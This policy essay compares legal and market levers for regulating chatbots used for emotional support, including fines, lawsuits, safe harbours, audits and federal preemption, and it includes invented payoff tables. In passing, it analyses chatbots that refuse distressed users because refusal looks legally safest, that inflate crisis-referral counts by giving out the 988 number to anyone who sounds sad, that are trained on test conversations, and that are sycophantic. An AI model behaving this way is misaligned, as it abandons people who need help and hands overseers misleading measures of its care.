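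A penalty counted per user could remove the incentive even if it were very small. In the same illustration, OpenAI keeps $125 million a year from 120 million people who seek support, or about $1 each. A penalty averaging slightly more than that would cancel the gain. If Illinois fined OpenAI its $10,000 maximum for every such user, the penalty would be nearly 10,000 times what is needed.

Lawmakers can easily set a penalty large enough to change a company's incentives, but they will find it harder to decide what to penalise. If a state fines OpenAI for every supportive conversation, a good reply costs the company as much as a bad one, and it saves money by refusing to talk. A fine that applies only when the chatbot ignores a clear sign of suicidal planning would give OpenAI a financial reason to improve the reply.

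Attorneys general have shown that they will bring large cases, and the Meta payments give them a reason to bring more. Their suits against OpenAI mainly attack its safety claims, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. A company that promised less about safety would be harder to sue this way, even if its chatbot were no safer.

A private right of action lets injured people and their lawyers enforce the law. They have a strong motive and can often read the whole conversation. The damages may be modest, however. In a social-media case in Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google liable for negligent design and set damages against Meta at $4.2 million, Fortune reported. OpenAI would need to pay about 30 claims of that size each year to lose the $125 million. Someone who slowly became more dependent on ChatGPT would probably recover far less than $4.2 million, and might not find a lawyer to take the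 case.

Legislators are also cautious about private suits. According to WilmerHale, SB 1119, which protects children who use companion chatbots, was the only one of California's new AI and privacy laws that let injured people sue. In the same session, the legislature removed a right to sue under part of the state's older wiretapping law.

### A safe harbour for tested care

A safe harbour can reward good care. Utah's is an affirmative defence, so the company has to prove it met the conditions. The safety policy it files with the state has to cover matters such as the involvement of licensed therapists and regular testing.

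Utah's defence has two weaknesses as a model for general-purpose assistants. It belongs to a law about mental-health chatbots, so OpenAI may have to concede that ChatGPT is one to use the defence. The defence also relies on a policy that the company writes itself. A state could fix both by opening the defence to any chatbot that passes an outside test.

The Meta settlement contains a standard of this kind, though for age checks. Within a year, the commercial age checks that Meta uses must misclassify no more than 10% of users aged 16 and 17 as adults, and no more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15. Meta must also test the checks every year. A crisis standard could, for example, require a safe response in at least 95% of 1,000 simulated conversations in which the user reveals a suicide plan after an hour of talking about something else. The tester would have to keep the conversations secret so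 that companies couldn't train on them. OpenAI can change its model at any time, so it would need to pass again after each major update.

*Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, by Agnew, Moore and colleagues, proposes most of what is needed: benchmarks that draw on clinicians' expertise, independent evaluators, and access to models for outside auditors. After tens of thousands of tests, they concluded that commercial chatbots did not reliably respond appropriately to people in crisis. If that remains true, few companies would qualify at first.

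A standard that is too easy to meet would take away families' claims and give them nothing in return. One that covers only crises would leave companies with little reason to reduce dependence that builds slowly, which testers find much harder to simulate than a crisis.

### Duties that begin with use

A use threshold would impose duties on the maker of any chatbot that enough people use as a therapist, however the maker describes it. Agnew and colleagues would instead require separate designations for therapeutic products and general-purpose models. That would help buyers tell the two apart, but if the maker chose the designation, OpenAI would choose "general-purpose" and continue as before.

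The European Union's Digital Services Act already bases some duties on size, with extra obligations for online platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot rule would need to count a particular kind of use, and legislators would have to decide what to count.

Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT's messages in the study that OpenAI staff co-wrote, so a threshold of 5% of conversations would exempt ChatGPT but cover a small therapy app. A threshold of one million distressed users a week would do the reverse. The number of people affected seems a better basis than the share of conversations, because a company with 1.2 billion users can harm many people through a small share of its traffic.

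The law would also have to specify the method of measurement. McBain and colleagues applied a strict and a loose definition to one collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the loose one produced a share 23 times as large. A company that could pick its own definition would pick the strict one. The classifier's mistakes would cause much larger errors than sampling would, since a random sample of about 75,000 conversations is enough to estimate a 2% share to within a tenth of a percentage point.

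Measuring use reduces privacy, because a person or a program has to read the conversations. EFF objects that the Meta settlement requires more monitoring of teenagers, and that none of the attorneys general promised not to seek the resulting data for their own investigations. The danger is greater with chatbots, because a user who thinks the state might read her messages about wanting to die may stop writing them. An auditor could reduce the risk by having software classify an anonymous sample of conversations and then deleting the sample.

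A company that passes the threshold should have to test long conversations and track how users who consent fare over time. Requiring it to keep the count below the threshold would only encourage it to turn people away.

### Audits and published data

California enacted two laws on AI auditing in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale reports that the state, like Connecticut and Virginia, now has a state-recognised framework for independent verification. The firm expects audits to become more important, but a list of recognised auditors doesn't by itself give OpenAI a reason to hire one to study its distressed users. SB 1119 does require audits, but for child safety in companion chatbots.

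An audit's value depends largely on who chooses the auditor and who reads the results. Under the Meta settlement, the company and a committee of attorneys general must agree on the auditor, who can examine raw data and internal communications. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen, of the non-profit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents won't see the data. According to The Next Web's *Meta is holding back $5.3bn*, the auditor will report annually for five years, half the agreement's term.

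Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee who testified at the trial, wants what he calls "effectiveness obligations", with independent measurement of the harm young people experience. An equivalent audit of ChatGPT would track users' symptoms. Checking that a crisis message exists and appears on time would be cheaper but reveal much less.

Publishing distress data puts pressure on a company's reputation, but it can hurt the wrong company. A company that searches carefully for suicidal users will find more of them than one that barely looks, so it may seem more dangerous. OpenAI published its estimates voluntarily, and states now accuse it of knowing about the harm. If every large company had to publish figures produced by the same method, none would suffer for publishing first.

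Mandatory reporting would be nearly useless if companies had to report the wrong figure. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies to report how often their companion chatbots referred users to crisis services. A chatbot could reach a high total by giving out the 988 number whenever someone sounds sad, so a high total wouldn't mean that it handles crises well.

### What the FTC has asked

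The Federal Trade Commission can demand information that researchers can't get. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta but not Anthropic, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations (FTC, 2025). The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, and the FTC opened it under a power meant for general studies rather than law enforcement.

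More than a year later, the inquiry doesn't appear to have produced a public report. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) in June that companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish "sometime next year", which would be quick, since such studies usually take about five years. The agency has the means to act, but for now Ferguson prefers to study the market, saying he didn't want "to learn about the market through enforcement". In October, the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents in a separate matter, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

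The report could still be valuable if it shows whether people who confide in chatbots stay longer or pay more. The whole calculation depends on this, and lawmakers currently have to guess.

### Limits on ads and data

A legal ban on ads beside conversations about distress would cost OpenAI very little, because its own policy already excludes them. The ban would therefore do little to change whether OpenAI tolerates the use of its chatbot as a therapist, but it would stop the company from weakening that policy when money is short. On the earlier assumptions, allowing those ads might bring in $40 million to $200 million a year.

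A limit on later use of the data would add more. OpenAI's policy leaves room for its ad system to draw on past chats, so lawmakers could forbid the company to use a conversation about anxiety to choose a later spa ad. They could also restrict the sale of chat records. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a blog post by Brinsa that draws on a bankruptcy filing, reports that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories. The deal depends on transferring the records without asking users again. The offer also suggests that large penalties have limited effect, since a company that sells for $10 million can't pay many claims of $5 million.

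These rules depend on what people say to the chatbot, and they don't take away anyone's access to help. Enforcement is less certain, because outsiders can test which ads appear but can't easily see which old conversation influenced the choice.

### Insurers and public payers

Insurers can change a company's costs without any new law. By late 2025, some large American insurers had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A company with such a policy would have to pay those claims itself. An insurer could also require the chatbot to pass a yearly test of how it responds to users in crisis as a condition of coverage. It would have good reason to check, because it pays when the chatbot fails.

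But OpenAI can do without insurance far more easily than a start-up can. On the earlier assumptions, the coordinated suits might cost it $83 million, or about 15 hours' revenue. A company such as Slingshot might have to close or stop offering therapy if it couldn't get cover. Exclusions could therefore remove specialised products from the market and leave their users with ChatGPT. Insurers also have no reason to care about a user who gets slowly worse and never sues.

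Public payment can make proven treatment worth selling. In the invented payoff example, clearance became the best option if it brought in more than $55 million of extra revenue a year, or more than 110,000 paid courses at $500 each. Medicare's new codes are a start, but they set no national price for the software.

Payment for a proven product would do little to change OpenAI's decision unless people preferred that product. Most of the former Ash users who turned to general-purpose AI gave instant access and cost as reasons, so a free treatment that requires a prescription would address cost but not instant access. A payer could also make part of the price depend on whether patients' symptoms improve. Unlike a fine, this would let the company earn more when patients recover.

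### Rules inside the company

A company could forbid managers from rewarding staff for increasing users' time on the product or daily visits. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent, but in October 2025 an internal memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5%. A useful rule would cover return visits as well as time spent, and let the people who test for dependence block a release even if it scores well in an A/B test.

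Such a rule could directly affect retained revenue, and it would leave users with a better chatbot instead of none. But it would be hard to enforce, because the managers who would have to follow it are also under pressure to increase growth, and outsiders wouldn't know if they stopped following it.

Publishing the rule against rewarding engagement would help. Ferguson told MLex that the FTC would apply its existing powers against deception and use what it learned to judge companies' claims about their products. If a company publicly promised not to reward engagement and then tied bonuses to daily user numbers, the FTC or a state could bring a fairly ordinary deception case. That legal risk would also give the company's lawyers a reason to advise against making the promise.

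### Which safeguards followed lawsuits

Several safeguards appeared soon after lawsuits or new laws, but this timing is weak evidence that the lawsuits or laws caused them. OpenAI explained its crisis safeguards on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, and announced the rerouting of sensitive conversations a week later. Parental controls followed in September. But OpenAI had introduced break reminders about three weeks before the suit, and was already trying to make its models less sycophantic after the public backlash that spring.

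Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. By then a judge had let most of Megan Garcia's claims against the company proceed, the FTC had opened its inquiry and California had passed SB 243. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Legal pressure very probably contributed, but it's impossible to say which part mattered most.

Ash's departure from Illinois is the clearest case of cause and effect, because Slingshot told users that the state's policy caused it. It is also the case where users had the most reason to turn to a general-purpose assistant.

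Comparing the companies that families sued with the ones they didn't would be a better test if the second group were unaffected by the lawsuits, but every chatbot company heard about the Raines' suit and could imagine being sued next.

A safeguard's existence also doesn't prove that it works. Brinsa cites a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. The test shows that the alerts can fail, but four accounts are too few to estimate how often.

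### Preemption and self-regulation

Congress could remove any state lever by passing a law that preempts, or overrides, state law. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to restrict some federal grants, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. The White House said it wouldn't target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage a state from passing one.

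Congress has considered several ways to go further:

- A bipartisan House draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- The White House offered to support online-safety laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.
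- A Senate draft would override state AI laws but give AI companies a duty of care, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible.

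Preemption would affect some levers more than others. In its legislative framework, the White House prefers to keep state laws that apply generally, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. That approach would probably preserve negligence and consumer-protection law, and therefore most of the suits against OpenAI. Laws written specifically for AI, such as Utah's safe harbour and California's audit rules, are more likely to be preempted. The House draft might allow a law about what a chatbot says to a depressed user, because that law concerns how people use AI and not how companies develop it. But OpenAI could argue that use and development can't be separated, because it controls the chatbot's replies through training.

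A federal duty of care could be stronger than the state laws it replaced, but only if injured people or an active agency could enforce it. Meanwhile, the uncertainty gives companies a reason to delay spending to comply with state rules that take effect in 2027.

The administration's other approach is to let the industry regulate itself. On 29 September 2026, the day before Governor Newsom's deadline for signing California's bills, Trump and leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a voluntary accord. It commits the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into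 law.

The accord doesn't displace any state law, and it gives harmed users no rights they can enforce. The auditor would assess whether a company's own controls work, so a company with no control on emotional dependence could pass. The audits might still help people sue, which the companies didn't intend. If an auditor warns a board committee that ChatGPT handles long conversations with suicidal users badly, and the board does nothing, a family's lawyer would want that report as evidence.

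### How the levers compare

| Lever | Changes a large term? | Depends on use? | Enforcer with means and motive? | Avoids worse help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or per-user penalties | Yes, if counted per user | Only if the law says so | Attorneys general; licensing agencies less so | No, if they penalise all support |
| Private right of action | Yes for deaths, rarely for slow decline | Mostly | Yes, families and lawyers | Doubtful, because refusal may look safest |
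| Safe harbour for tested care | Yes, where liability is already high | Yes, if open to any chatbot | Company must prove it passed | Yes |
| Duties above a use threshold | Depends on the duty | Yes | Only with access to data | Yes, if the duty is to improve care |
| Independent audits | Not alone | Yes, if they sample conversations | Weak if the company picks the auditor | Yes |
| Published distress data | Perhaps, through reputation | Yes | Weak without a common method | Mostly |
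| Limits on ads and data | No | Yes | Partly, since data use is hard to see | Yes |
| Insurers' conditions | For start-ups, not for OpenAI | Only through claims | Yes, insurers | Doubtful, if small firms close |
| Public payment for proven tools | For digital therapeutics | No, it depends on authorisation | Yes, payers | Yes |
| Internal rules on engagement | Possibly | Yes | Weak | Yes |

No single lever passes every test, but a private right of action and a safe harbour could offset each other's weaknesses. The right to sue makes harm expensive for companies, which may respond by refusing to help distressed users. A safe harbour would reward them for helping, but it has no value to a company that nobody is likely to sue.

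Suppose a company has 20 serious incidents a year, each with a 50% chance of leading to a $5 million payment. Improving the chatbot costs $15 million and prevents 8 of the incidents. Refusing distressed users costs $40 million, mostly in lost profit. A safe harbour halves the chance of payment, and writing and filing a policy costs $1 million. The table shows the yearly cost of each choice in millions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

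| Company's choice | Right to sue alone | With a safe harbour for filing a policy | With a safe harbour for passing a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse distressed users | **40** | 40 | 40 |
| Leave the chatbot as it is | 50 | **26** | 50 |
| Improve the chatbot | 45 | 31 | **30** |

If users can sue and there is no safe harbour, the company refuses to let the chatbot be used for therapy. If the company can qualify for a safe harbour by filing a policy, it files one and leaves the chatbot unchanged, which is the worst result for users who stay. It improves the chatbot only if the safe harbour requires a test that the existing version would fail.

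If the improvements needed to pass cost more than $25 million instead of $15 million, refusal becomes the cheapest option again. A state could prevent that by starting with a standard that a careful company can afford and raising it as the technology improves. The state could later add a measure of users' symptoms over several months, because a chatbot can pass every crisis test without improving a user's depression.
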